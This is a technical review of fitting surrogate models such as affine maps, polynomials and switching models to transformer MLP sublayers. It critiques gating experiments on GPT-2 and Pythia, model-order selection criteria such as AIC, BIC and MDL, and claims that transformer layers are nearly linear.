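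Fitting such a model is difficult because both the regions and the maps are unknown at the start. If the regions were known, each map could be fitted by ordinary least squares, and if the maps were known, each data point could be assigned to the map that fits it best. The full problem in *Identification of Probability weighted ARX models with arbitrary domains* (2020) also includes choosing the number of regions and the number of past values to use.

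An MLP with ReLU neurons is exactly piecewise affine because the pattern of active neurons determines the affine map, as *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) explains for whole networks. Crossing a boundary between regions turns one neuron on or off and changes the slope matrix, but the output does not jump because the neuron's value is zero there. GPT-2's MLPs use GELU, which is smooth, so they are only approximately piecewise affine.

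This exact description is far too large to serve as a surrogate. A ReLU MLP with 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons can have more than 10⁷⁰⁰ regions, and in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues almost every test point was the only one in its region. A useful switching surrogate must use only a few regions or a rule that takes very little compute.

### A switch for every neuron

*Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TARDIS, a system whose switching rule takes little computation. TARDIS finds a range that holds most of each neuron's inputs and fits a straight line to the activation function there. If every neuron uses its linear fit, the two weight matrices can be multiplied into one. For each token, a small predictor estimates which neurons' inputs fall outside their ranges, and the system replaces those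 neurons' linear contributions with the true ones.

Without these corrections, using straight lines throughout Falcon-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, reduced its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words in fiction, from 75% to zero in Hu and colleagues' experiments. With the corrections, TARDIS cut the MLPs' parameters by 80% and ran up to 1.6 times as fast, but accuracy fell by 10.9%.

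They attribute the success to highly concentrated inputs, since about 65% of a neuron's inputs fall within 20% of its total range. Normally distributed inputs would be almost as concentrated, with 65% of a sample of 20,000 values lying within about 23% of the range.

TARDIS also gives little evidence on whether a few regions would be enough. If each linear range covers 85% of a neuron's inputs, an MLP with 10,000 neurons has about 1,500 neurons out of range on an average token, and the set of out-of-range neurons changes from token to token.

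### Balogh's gate

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh uses one switch for the whole MLP, with an affine map on one side and the original MLP on the other. (This is only half a surrogate, since one branch is the system itself.) The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit an affine map to the MLP by ridge regression.
2. Run text through the model with the original MLP and again with the affine map. At each position, record the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the actual next token. The cost of going linear is δ = L_lin − L_full. The training set has 25,000 to 50,000 positions.
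3. Label a token "linear" if its δ is at or below the median and "full MLP" otherwise. If the affine map lowers the loss on fewer than 5% of tokens, use the 25th percentile instead of the median.
4. Rescale each coordinate of the MLP's input x to mean zero and variance 1, and train a logistic classifier, g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), to predict the label.
5. On new text, use the affine map wherever g(x) is above 0.5 and the full MLP everywhere else.

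Since g(x) exceeds 0.5 exactly when w·x + b is positive, the gate divides the input space with a single flat boundary. The gate has one weight per dimension plus the constant b, or 1,025 parameters for GPT-2 Medium. (Balogh gives 769, which is right for a model of width 768.) Gates with a small hidden layer were not consistently better in GPT-2 Medium.

When applied to one GPT-2 layer at a time without fine-tuning, these gates sent 25 to 56% of tokens to the affine map and raised perplexity by less than 1%. Balogh estimates that gating layers 1 to 23 of GPT-2 Medium would save 21% of the model's computation, but reports neither the perplexity with all the gates running together nor a measured speed-up.

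At 4 of the 23 layers, the gated model was better than the original, by at most 0.10%. Balogh concludes that the full MLP overfits there, but chance could easily explain improvements this small. If δ has a standard deviation of about 0.3, the sampling error on 12,000 evaluation tokens is between 0.1 and 0.2%. Each figure is also for the best of four gates, which makes a small improvement by chance more likely.

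### Why a weak gate is good enough

The gates are poor classifiers. Their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "linear" token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "full MLP" token, is between 0.54 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. It seems odd that such a weak gate could let a linear map replace so much of the MLP's work with so little degradation.

Balogh explains this by the skewed distribution of δ. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median δ is 0.003, which lowers the probability of the actual next token by 0.3%, and the 95th percentile is 0.45, which lowers it by 36%. Most routing mistakes therefore do little harm, and the gate mainly has to avoid the few with a large δ.

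The explanation is correct but incomplete. The AUC is also a bad measure of how well the gate finds tokens with a large δ. The labels split tokens at the median, so separating a δ of 0.002 from one of 0.004 counts as much as catching a δ of 2. The gate was never trained to find the largest values, so a better test would use a gate trained to pick out the 10% of tokens with the largest δ.

The labels are also noisy. The 5% of tokens with the largest δ at layer 12 add at least 0.0225 to the average δ. But replacing the MLP entirely raises perplexity by only 1.6 to 2.5% in this part of the model, which means an average δ of 0.016 to 0.025. Gains and losses on the other 95% of tokens must then almost cancel, so the affine map improves the prediction on many of them. A small change in the prediction can help or hurt depending on the next token, which is not an input to the gate, so even a perfect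 gate would have an AUC well below 1. The distance between the two predicted distributions would be a less noisy label because it doesn't depend on the next token.

Balogh does not report the obvious baseline, sending the same share of tokens to the affine map at random, but it can be estimated. If the increases in loss at different positions simply add up, random routing causes the same share of the increase that would come from sending every token to the map. In layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, sending 40% of tokens at random would raise perplexity by about 0.6 to 1.0%, so a gate that chooses tokens little better than chance could keep the rise under 1%.

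The gates do beat this baseline, though. The table compares them at the first layer of four models.

| Model | Affine map for all tokens | Share sent by the gate | Random routing (estimate) | Gate (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | +1.8% | 53.5% | +0.9% | +0.4% |
| Pythia-160M | +16.9% | 18.0% | +2.9% | +1.6% |
| Pythia-410M | +9.5% | 34.9% | +3.2% | +1.3% |
| Pythia-1B | +27.1% | 8.2% | +2.0% | +0.1% |

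The gate cuts the penalty by about half in two of these cases and by more in the others, so the input vector contains some information about which tokens need the full MLP.

The share of tokens sent to the affine map is a poor measure of how linear a layer is. The median rule labels half of the tokens "linear" in almost any layer, however nonlinear its MLP. This may be why the average share is around 40% in both GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-410M, although affine maps degrade Pythia much more.

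### Do some words need the full MLP?

Whether a token was a function word, such as "the" or "of", hardly correlated with δ in GPT-2 Medium, though it correlated with the gate's direction at 0.18 to 0.62 across the layers. Balogh had first thought that the gate was separating function words from content words. Thirteen features of each token, including its frequency, part of speech and position, together explained 0.2% of the variance of δ at layer 1, 1.3% at layer 12 and 0.8% at layer 23.

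In a more direct test, Balogh collected 221 tokens that had an average δ above 0.05 at layer 12 over at least ten occurrences in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of these, 149 appeared often enough in other Wikipedia articles to check. Only 47 of the 149 were still above the threshold, and 40 had a negative average. The correlation between the old and new averages was 0.041 on the other Wikipedia articles and −0.062 on the fiction in LAMBADA.

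This is good evidence against building a router from such lists, but weaker evidence that the word doesn't matter. With a standard deviation of about 0.3, an average over ten occurrences has a standard error of nearly 0.1, twice the threshold. Many tokens must have made the list by luck, and their averages would drop on any new text. On fiction, the correlation of −0.062 can't be distinguished from zero with 100 tokens, so it doesn't support Balogh's description of the list as "worse than random".

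Balogh also split each input vector into the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers had added to it, then trained a gate on each part. The AUCs were:

| Layer | Full input | Embedding only | Added by earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.538 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.575 |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.567 | 0.605 |

The conclusion that routing is "fully contextual" fits only the last row. At layers 1 and 12, the embedding does almost as well as the full input. Another column, "Token Type", lists scores of 0.545, 0.579 and 0.607. Balogh doesn't explain this column, but if it reports results for a gate given only the token's category, those scores contradict the conclusion.

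The part added by earlier layers also contains information about the current token, which this test counts as context. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports many neurons, mostly in the first two layers, that respond to one particular word or part of a word. These neurons write information about the current token into the residual stream.

As a last attempt, Balogh grouped the input vectors into 20 clusters at each of three layers. No cluster was consistently easy or hard to linearise. This weakens the case for a surrogate with a few regions, but δ is noisy for individual tokens, so we should expect a wide spread within each cluster.

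### Eight neurons in GPT-2 small

After polynomials failed to fit the nonlinear residual, Balogh looked for a switch inside the MLP. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* describes one in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 small. Balogh took 500,000 Wikipedia tokens and compared the quarter with the smallest nonlinear residuals to the 5% with the largest. Seven neurons each fired on 75 to 99% of the first group and 16 to 26% of the second. Neuron 2123 did the opposite, firing on 0.4% of the first group and 80.7% of the second.

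Balogh calls the seven neurons a consensus and neuron 2123 an exception handler. The next table groups tokens by how many of the seven are on. The last column shows how much perplexity rises on those tokens when the output of the whole MLP is set to zero.

| Neurons on (of 7) | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 on | Length of MLP output | Perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | +43.3% |
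| 1 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 | +32.6% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 | +26.7% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 | +17.6% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | +10.1% |

The trend is steady, and these neurons evidently track how much the MLP matters. But removing the MLP also removes its linear part, so the last column doesn't show which tokens need *nonlinear* processing. Replacing the MLP with its affine map at each level would show that.

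The extreme group, tokens with none of the seven neurons active, is also small and accounts for only about 5% of the total loss from removing the MLP. Tokens with five or more of the seven active account for about 60% because there are so many such tokens.

Other evidence for a switch is weaker than it looks. Neuron 2123 and each of the seven are 93 to 98% "mutually exclusive", meaning that when at least one of the pair fires, the other is usually off. For one of these pairs the figure is 95.7%, but it would be 89% for two independent neurons with the same firing rates. Balogh also compared the eight neurons with 1,000 random sets, and none of the random sets showed as steep a trend in the firing of the eighth neuron. But the eight had been selected from 3,072 neurons for their contrast, and a fair control would repeat that selection.

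### On/off patterns and the majority guess

If the MLP works like a set of switches, knowing whether each neuron is on should be as useful as knowing its exact value. Balogh tested this by using eight neurons to predict whether a token's nonlinear residual is in the top quarter. Only one of the eight is among the seven above. Accuracy was 79.2% with on/off values and 78.8% with exact values.

Always answering "no" would score 75%, so the eight neurons improve on that baseline by about four points, whether the predictor uses their exact values or only their on/off states. This means there was little information for the on/off version to lose. Exact values did clearly better at predicting the length of the MLP's output, with an R² of 0.36 against 0.22 for the on/off states.

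### Does neuron 2123 switch anything?

Setting neuron 2123 to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1% at every level of consensus, and forcing it on has no measurable effect. Balogh concludes that the neuron is "diagnostic, not causal". The structure of an MLP already rules out a literal switch, because all 3,072 neurons receive the same input in parallel and none can turn another on or off.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a competing explanation of what this neuron does, listing it among six "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 small. These neurons have unusually large weights but write in directions that the model's final matrix, which turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, maps to nearly zero. They mainly change the length of the residual-stream vector. The last layer normalisation divides by that length,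 so a longer vector shrinks all the scores and makes the model less confident, usually without changing its top prediction.

To check this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value, with the normalisation either free to respond or frozen. Freezing it removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons but made no significant difference for randomly chosen ones. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives further support. In a version of GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned to work without the division, the three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss.

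This account would explain several of Balogh's findings. If neuron 2123 has large output weights, the neuron itself contributes to the larger norm of the MLP's output when it fires. Its lack of effect on perplexity is also less surprising, since lower confidence reduces the loss on wrong predictions and increases it on right ones, and these changes can cancel. Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute changes in loss, which prevents this cancellation.

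Confidence may also matter for Balogh's claim that the MLP contributes only noise when all seven neurons are on. On those tokens, the MLP on average lowers the probability of the correct next token to 0.85 times its value without the MLP. Yet removing the MLP raises perplexity by 10.1% on the same tokens, so its contribution can't be just noise. Both results make sense if the MLP makes the model less confident, which slightly increases the loss on good predictions but prevents very large losses on bad ones. A router that skipped the MLP on these tokens would then incur those large losses.

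### Larger models

Balogh reports that the pattern doesn't recur in GPT-2 Medium or Large. In layer 11 of Medium, neuron 2123 fires on about 2% of tokens regardless of the other neurons' activity, and the length of the MLP's output vector hardly changes. The last layer of Large shows only a weak trend.

But these checks reused the neuron numbers from GPT-2 small, as Balogh acknowledges in the appendix. Neuron numbering is arbitrary, so neuron 2123 in one model has no connection with neuron 2123 in another. Layer 11 also isn't the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24. The three entropy neurons that Baroni and colleagues studied in that model are in the last layer, numbered 1083, 1108 and 3144. So the pattern has not been replicated, but nobody has properly looked for it.

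Balogh suggests that clean switching might be a side effect of limited capacity. An MLP with only 3,072 neurons might have to make sharp on/off distinctions, while the 4,096 neurons of GPT-2 Medium or the 5,120 of Large allow smoother ones. If so, switching should be sharper in narrower models and might return in larger ones after pruning. So far, the only evidence that clean switching fades with size comes from the reused neuron numbers. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models of up to seven billion parameters, so a fresh search of the last MLP in larger models might well find a counterpart to neuron 2123.

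## Choosing the order of a surrogate

Every family of surrogates has at least one model order, a setting for its size such as the degree of a polynomial, the number of branches in a block-oriented model or the number of regions in a switching model. A larger model that contains the smaller ones as special cases fits the fitting data at least as well, so choosing by fitting error alone always favours the largest model. Statisticians have several rules for choosing a smaller model, but designed most of them for noisy data.

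### Four selection rules

The two best-known rules add a penalty for every coefficient. With n tokens, p coefficients, a residual sum of squares RSS and errors assumed to be Gaussian, the researcher picks the model with the lowest value of one of these:

AIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2p

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln n

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the probability of the data under the model, averaged over all values of its coefficients.

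*Model Selection Techniques* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) explains that AIC and BIC suit different situations. If one of the candidates is true, the probability that BIC selects the smallest true candidate approaches 1 as the sample grows. AIC has the better guarantee when none is true, because in large samples its choice predicts about as well as the best candidate. *Bayesian Model Selection for Misspecified Models in Linear Regression* (De Kock and Eggers, 2017) notes that BIC, unlike AIC, assumes that one of the candidates is true.

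Minimum description length (MDL) selects the model order that gives the shortest total description of the model and the data. The description consists of the model itself and whatever else is needed to reconstruct the data. A higher order makes the first part longer and the second part shorter. The choice of how to encode the model affects which order is selected.

Cross-validation fits each model on part of the data and scores it on the rest. It needs no formula for the errors, but it assumes that the held-out data are independent of the fitting data and resemble the data on which the model will be used. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so whole documents should be held out.

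In *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) tested these penalties on seven known formulas. For each formula, they generated 100 noisy data points and 100 wrong formulas that fitted those points better than the true one. MDL and BIC were the most likely to pick the true formula, and MDL's top choices had the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new data in six of the seven cases, but no penalty was best in every case. The penalties also had two advantages that they lack on a sublayer: the data contained real noise, and the true formula was among the candidates.

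### No true degree

Ding and colleagues show why the second advantage matters by fitting models that predict each value of a series from its last k values, with k up to 15. When the series depended on its last three values, k = 3 predicted best at every sample size from 100 to 3,000. When they generated the series by a rule that no finite k reproduces exactly, the best k kept rising with the sample size, because more data made smaller effects worth estimating.

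A polynomial surrogate for a GELU MLP has no true degree, because the GELU is not a polynomial, so the best degree found with 10,000 tokens may well be lower than the best found with a million. The number of branches in a block-oriented model does have a true value, but this is the width of the MLP, which is listed in the model's configuration.

### When all the error is misfit

Like sublayers, simulation codes have no noise. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) pointed out in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* that running such a code twice with the same inputs gives identical outputs. A surrogate's residual is therefore misfit, even if it is convenient to call it noise.

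AIC's penalty of 2 per coefficient can be wrong when the model is misspecified. Lv and Liu (2010) note in *Model selection principles in misspecified models* that the standard derivations of AIC and BIC assume a correct model. Takeuchi's criterion generalises AIC by dropping this assumption. According to *On Statistical Efficiency in Learning* (2020), Takeuchi's criterion agrees with cross-validation in large samples and reduces to AIC when the model is correct.

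A straight line fitted to one ReLU neuron shows the size of the correction. Let the input z be standard normal, and let e be the residual. Takeuchi's correction counts the slope as

E[e²z²] / E[e²]

parameters. If e were independent noise, this would equal 1, as AIC assumes. But e is |z|/2 minus its average, so it is largest for extreme inputs, which also have the most influence on the slope. The ratio works out at exactly 3, and AIC's penalty for that slope is a third of what it should be.

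Lv and Liu derive generalised versions of both criteria, and *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Misspecified Models* (Basu, Feng and Lv, 2014) extends them to models with very many inputs. Lv and Liu's versions treat the inputs as fixed and use the covariance of the outputs given those inputs. That covariance is zero for a sublayer, so the formulas would need reworking to treat the choice of text as the source of randomness.

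### BIC with 500,000 tokens

Suppose a researcher has 500,000 tokens, as many as Balogh used to look for a switch in GPT-2 small, and wants to know whether to add quadratic terms to a linear surrogate. For one output, adding k terms lowers BIC if

n·ln(RSS₀/RSS₁) > k·ln n

where RSS₀ belongs to the linear model and RSS₁ to the larger one. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.12. At width 768 there are 295,296 squares and products, so the logarithm of the ratio must exceed 295,296 × 13.12 / 500,000, or about 7.75. The residual variance therefore has to fall by a factor of about 2,300, and it must do so in each output separately.

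This is far more than good prediction requires. By the textbook formula for least squares with independent errors, a fitted quadratic with this many coefficients has about 2.5 times the error of the best quadratic on new tokens. If the best quadratic had a tenth of the linear map's residual variance, the fitted one would have about a quarter of the linear map's error on new tokens, but BIC would still reject it.

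With fewer terms the answer changes completely. The next table shows how far the residual variance must fall for three sets of quadratic terms.

| Quadratic terms added | Number of terms | Required fall, AIC | Required fall, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All squares and products of 768 inputs | 295,296 | 69% | 99.96% |
| Squares of the 3,072 neurons' pre-activations | 3,072 | 1.2% | 7.7% |
| All squares and products of 50 principal components | 1,275 | 0.5% | 3.3% |

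For Gaussian inputs, the terms in either of the first two rows can express the MLP's best quadratic approximation. If that approximation removed half of the residual variance, BIC would select order one with the terms written out in full and order two with the terms written as squares. (The second row has an unfair advantage, because BIC doesn't charge for the 2.4 million input weights that define the squares. Whether it should depends on whether the surrogate's user already has the model.)

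The requirement in the last row is easy to satisfy, but it applies to a different function, the average output given 50 principal components of the input. Balogh compressed the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium to 50 components before clustering it, and they kept 61% of the variance at layer 1, 37% at layer 12 and 56% at layer 23. Whatever the MLP does with the discarded directions then acts as noise.

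The fall in residual variance that BIC requires also depends on the number of tokens. With 6.7 million tokens, halving the variance is enough for BIC to accept all 295,296 terms. A statement such as "BIC selects a linear model for this MLP" therefore means little without the coordinates and the number of tokens.

### Fixing the noise level doesn't help

Swinburne and Perez (2024) trace the problem to its source in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, which deals with fast substitutes for quantum chemistry calculations. The usual BIC estimates the noise variance from the residuals, so it mistakes misfit for noise. For a deterministic system they fix the noise variance σ² at its true, very small value. For one output the criterion becomes

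BIC = RSS/σ² + p·ln n + a term for the curvature of the likelihood

Suppose the rounding error in a sublayer's output has a standard deviation one thousandth that of the output. Adding all 295,296 quadratic terms would then be worthwhile if they explained roughly 0.001% more of the output variance. Under the usual BIC, the residual had to fall by a factor of 2,300 on the same data to justify adding them.

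The new version has the opposite problem and accepts too many terms. Even k useless terms reduce RSS by about k times the misfit variance, because they fit accidental patterns in the sample. Dividing by a tiny σ² makes this reduction look like a huge gain, so the criterion accepts the useless terms whenever the misfit variance is more than a few dozen times σ². This does little harm when tokens vastly outnumber coefficients, as in the case Swinburne and Perez study. With 295,296 terms and 500,000 tokens, it would more than double the error on new text.

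Description length has the same difficulty, since the number of bits needed to encode the residuals depends on how precisely the receiver needs the outputs. At full precision and with enough tokens, the shortest message contains the MLP itself and no residuals. The researcher has to choose a tolerance, and it is more honest to state it directly, for example as 1% of the output variance on held-out documents. Schoukens and Ljung likewise advise that users can accept structural errors below a level they set themselves, even when validation clearly detects them.

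### One neuron, several orders

Held-out data solve the problem of overfitting, but the selected order can still mislead. Take a single ReLU neuron whose input is Gaussian with variance 1. With unlimited data, the Hermite expansion gives the exact share of the output variance that a polynomial of each degree explains:

| Highest degree | Mean input −1 | Mean input 0 | Mean input +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
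| 1 | 36.8% | 73.3% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 79.6% | 96.7% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 96.7% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 96.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

At a mean of −1, the separate shares of the first five orders are 36.8, 42.8, 14.3, 0 and 2.9%, so only a fifth-degree polynomial fits as well as a quadratic does at a mean of 0. A researcher using a 90% threshold would report order three for the first column, order two for the second and order one for the last.

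The mechanism is the same in all three columns and is about as sharp a switch as a transformer contains. Around a mean of 0 it looks quadratic, because a parabola bends in nearly the same way over the range of typical inputs. The smooth GELU has almost the same shares there, so the order also can't be used to distinguish a kinked curve from a smooth one.

A switch whose output jumps is easier to recognise than a ReLU, in which only the slope jumps. If a neuron gave 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, a fifth-degree polynomial would explain only 79% of the variance for inputs with a mean of 0. Squared error is not very sensitive to a jump in slope. The fitted order measures the shape of a function over the inputs it received, and different operations can have the same shape over those inputs.

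### When an effective order is well defined

In some settings, a transformer has a definite polynomial order. *Asymptotic Study of In-Context Learning with Random Transformers through Equivalent Models* (Demir and Doğan, 2025) proves this for a small model that learns from examples in its input. Each input contains ℓ pairs of a d-dimensional vector and a number, all generated by one hidden rule, followed by a new vector whose number the model must predict. The model has one attention layer without a softmax, followed by an MLP with m neurons. The MLP's input weights are random and fixed, and training changes only its output weights.

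The theorem applies when the vector size, the number of examples per sequence, the number of training sequences, the number of hidden rules used in training and the number of neurons all grow together in fixed proportions. In that limit, the model has the same average prediction error as one that replaces the activation function σ with

σ̂(x) = Σ_k (c_k/k!)·He_k(x) + c*·z, with k running from 0 to r

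where the c_k are the Hermite coefficients of σ and z is random Gaussian noise. The constant c* gives the noise the same variance as all the omitted orders together. So the terms above degree r still matter, but only as noise.

In simulations with d = 80, the errors of the two models matched for both ReLU and tanh as the number of training sequences, the context length and the number of neurons varied. The theorem doesn't give a value for r, which depends on the activation function and on how the neurons' inputs relate to the rule the model has to learn. Demir and Doğan report that a small value is enough in practice.

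Several conditions make the order well defined here. Random weights give every neuron a Gaussian input with mean 0 and variance 1, so there is a single operating point. They also make the neurons' inputs only weakly correlated, so the high-order parts of different neurons are almost unrelated. The amount of training data grows at a fixed rate, so the order can't keep rising with the sample size as it does in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

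A trained language model meets none of these conditions. Its neurons have many different operating points, and training has aligned their weights with one another and with the data. The theorem also equates only the average errors of the two models. The polynomial model contains random noise, so its prediction for a particular input can differ from the transformer's. Even where the theorem applies, the order describes performance on a task, and choosing by variance explained would give a different order.

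### Variance explained or replacement cost

Selecting a surrogate's order by variance explained can give a different result from selecting it by how much perplexity rises when the surrogate replaces the sublayer. In the first MLP of llama-160m, Whipp's bilinear term adds less than 0.01 to R², so a rule requiring that gain would reject it, but a rule based on perplexity would keep it. For the two TinyLlama MLPs where a linear map fits badly but raises perplexity only a little, a lenient perplexity limit would accept the linear map, but almost any R² threshold would reject it.

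Variance explained is the better guide to the function that the sublayer computes. To judge whether the extra detail of a higher order matters to the rest of the model, it is better to replace the sublayer with the surrogate and measure the rise in perplexity. This rise is harder to use for choosing an order, because least squares doesn't minimise perplexity, and a higher order can fit better yet raise perplexity more. The measurements are also noisy, so a small difference in perplexity between two orders may be due to chance.

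Retraining a model after swapping in a low-order surrogate can hide the performance lost in the swap, as it did for Whipp's surrogate in GPT-2. Balogh replaced four MLPs of GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps and fine-tuned the rest of the model, which brought perplexity 10.2% below that of the original. Fine-tuning the unmodified model lowered perplexity by 14.8%, so the linear maps did reduce performance. Only a version that gated between the maps and the full MLPs did better than this control, lowering perplexity by 17.3%. Balogh's conclusion that the nonlinear MLPs were "actively harmful" at these layers doesn't follow from the fully linear result.

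### A protocol for sublayers

The following procedure avoids most of these problems:

1. Divide the text by document into three parts, one for fitting the surrogates, one for choosing the order and one for the final scores. Choosing and scoring on the same documents makes the winner look better than it is.
2. State the coordinates and fit every order in them, starting with a constant (order zero) and the linear map. Repeat with half the tokens. If the preferred order changes, the sample size is still determining the answer.
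3. For each order, record the held-out R² and the rise in perplexity without retraining. Include the rise from deleting the sublayer for comparison.
4. Fix the selection rule in advance, for example the lowest order within 1% of the output variance of the best. Try at least two orders beyond the apparent winner, since a ReLU neuron can gain nothing from one degree and something from the next.
5. Score the same fitted surrogates on a second corpus of a different kind, such as computer code. Schoukens and Ljung describe a model of an electronic oscillator that predicted well on new data from the same part of an experiment and failed on another part. The two input signals had nearly the same maximum amplitude and frequency content, but the second drove the system into states that the fitting data had not covered. Polynomials of high degree are especially prone to this.
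6. Repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the sublayer with random weights. Feed it the same recorded inputs, and rescale each neuron so that its pre-activation keeps the mean and variance it had in the trained model. If the copy needs the same order, that order comes from the activation function and the operating points, and says nothing about how training arranged the weights.
7. Report both scores for every order as a curve, with intervals from resampling whole documents. A curve that climbs from 73% to 97% at degree two and a curve that creeps past 90% at degree five can't be told apart from a single "selected order" once the threshold changes.

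## What a fitted order says about where nonlinear computation happens

Fitting surrogates to every sublayer of a model shows what order of surrogate each one needs. These orders don't necessarily show where the model's nonlinear computation happens, since a sublayer that a linear map fits well may still do some of it.

A sublayer that is exactly affine on all its inputs adds no nonlinearity, so the inference from its order to its role in the model holds. Real sublayers are rarely that simple, and for them the inference can fail in several ways.

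### A large input hides a small nonlinear output

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported that whole transformer layers are almost perfectly linear. They recorded the token vectors before and after each layer, centred both sets and scaled each to a total squared length of 1. With X̃ for the scaled inputs and Ỹ for the scaled outputs, their score is

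linearity score = 1 − min_A ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

The best linear map from a layer's input to its output had an R² of about 0.99 in models from the GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM families.

However, a layer's output contains its input because of the residual connection. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the input, the scores fell significantly. They attribute the high scores partly to how little each layer adds.

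A short calculation gives the exact size of this effect. Let f(x) be what the layer adds to x. Since x is a linear function of itself, the best linear approximation of x + f(x) is x plus the best linear approximation of f(x), and both have the same nonlinear residual. If S is the score with the residual connection and R² is the score for f alone, then

1 − S = (1 − R²)·Var(f) / Var(x + f)

The table shows S for the worst case, in which f has no linear part at all and R² is zero.

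| Size of f relative to x (standard deviation) | Score with the residual connection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.96 |
| 30% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

A completely nonlinear contribution therefore still gives a score of 0.99 if it is a tenth the size of the input.

Measurements without the residual connection vary much more. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) found that a linear map leaves 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained for the feed-forward (MLP) term in BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions. Whipp's R² values for single MLPs range from 0.22 to 0.996. Salfati also removes the residual connection and still reports about 0.95 for GPT-2's layers at every depth. That figure was scored differently, as described earlier, and also appears to come from the same text that Salfati used for fitting.

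The artefact can also create a false trend over depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle and stays low until the last few layers. A score that includes the residual connection would therefore rise in the second half of this model even if every layer's own contribution were equally nonlinear.

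A few directions can also dominate the score. Salfati found that after one early layer of GPT-2, two of the 768 directions account for 90% of the variance in the residual stream. A linear map that predicted only those two directions correctly would get a high score.

The formula also helps explain a result that Razzhigaev and colleagues found contradictory. When they trained small models with a penalty that pulled the vectors of neighbouring layers closer together, the layers' own contributions became less linear. S and R² can move in opposite directions because a smaller f raises S, even if f itself becomes more nonlinear.

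They report that linearity falls during pretraining and rises during fine-tuning, but they measured the first trend with the residual connection included and the second without it. Layers that added larger outputs as pretraining went on would produce the first trend even if their own linearity did not change.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses a related measure based on a layer's Jacobian. It writes the Jacobian as J = I + R, where I is the identity matrix from the residual connection and R is the layer's own contribution, and uses the ratio ‖R‖/‖J‖ to measure how much the layer adds. The ratio doesn't measure nonlinearity, since a purely linear layer can have a large R.

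The high scores are accurate in that a layer that adds little is a nearly linear step. But they are little help in locating the nonlinear computation, which may be in the remaining 1%. In one OPT model, Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the errors of the linear fit had a long tail, with a few tokens far from linear. They suggest that these rare cases strongly influence the model's behaviour.

### Degrees multiply through depth

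Let p, q, r and s be independent inputs with mean zero. One layer multiplies them in pairs and writes pq and rs into the residual stream, and the next layer writes the product of those two values, pqrs. Each layer is exactly quadratic, so a chart of orders would show two for both, but together they produce a fourth-degree interaction that neither produces alone. No polynomial of degree three or less in the original inputs explains any of the final output's variance.

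A chain of L quadratic layers can have degree 2^L. An attention sublayer without softmax is cubic, so a layer that combines it with a subsequent quadratic MLP has degree six. Twelve such layers could reach degree 6¹², about 2.2 billion, even without normalisation.

This is only an upper limit, and the high-degree terms may be tiny. If each of two layers adds a tenth of the square of its input, the result is

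x + 0.2x² + 0.02x³ + 0.001x⁴

A quadratic describes this well for inputs of ordinary size. But in the pqrs example the top-degree term is the whole output, so the orders of the parts do not determine the effective order of the whole.

High-order terms from different sublayers can also cancel. If one MLP writes z² into some direction of the residual stream and a later one writes −z² into the same direction, both are strongly nonlinear, but these terms sum to zero and don't affect the model's output unless another sublayer reads that direction in between.

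A chain of linear maps is linear, so the cumulative effect of linear transformations can't produce nonlinear outcomes, although Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest it might. Seemingly linear blocks can still combine into nonlinear outcomes, as their paper notes, but the nonlinearity has to come from the small part that each linear fit misses. If every layer had a score of 0.99 and the missed parts were unrelated, about 28% of the variance after 32 layers would be nonlinear in the original input.

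### Instruction vectors

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, found an interaction between layers in real language models. They studied how OLMo-2, a family of open models, stores an instruction such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym". They ran a prompt with the instruction and saved the residual-stream vector at the instruction's last token. Then they ran the query with a filler token in place of the instruction, and replaced the filler's vector at one or two layers with the saved one. If the model ranked the right answer higher, the saved vector must have carried some of the instruction.

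Replacing the vectors at two layers often helped more than the two single replacements added together. On the task of saying whether an animal can fly, for example, replacing the vectors at layers 3 and 7 together helped much more than replacing either alone. Testing one layer at a time would have underestimated the importance of both.

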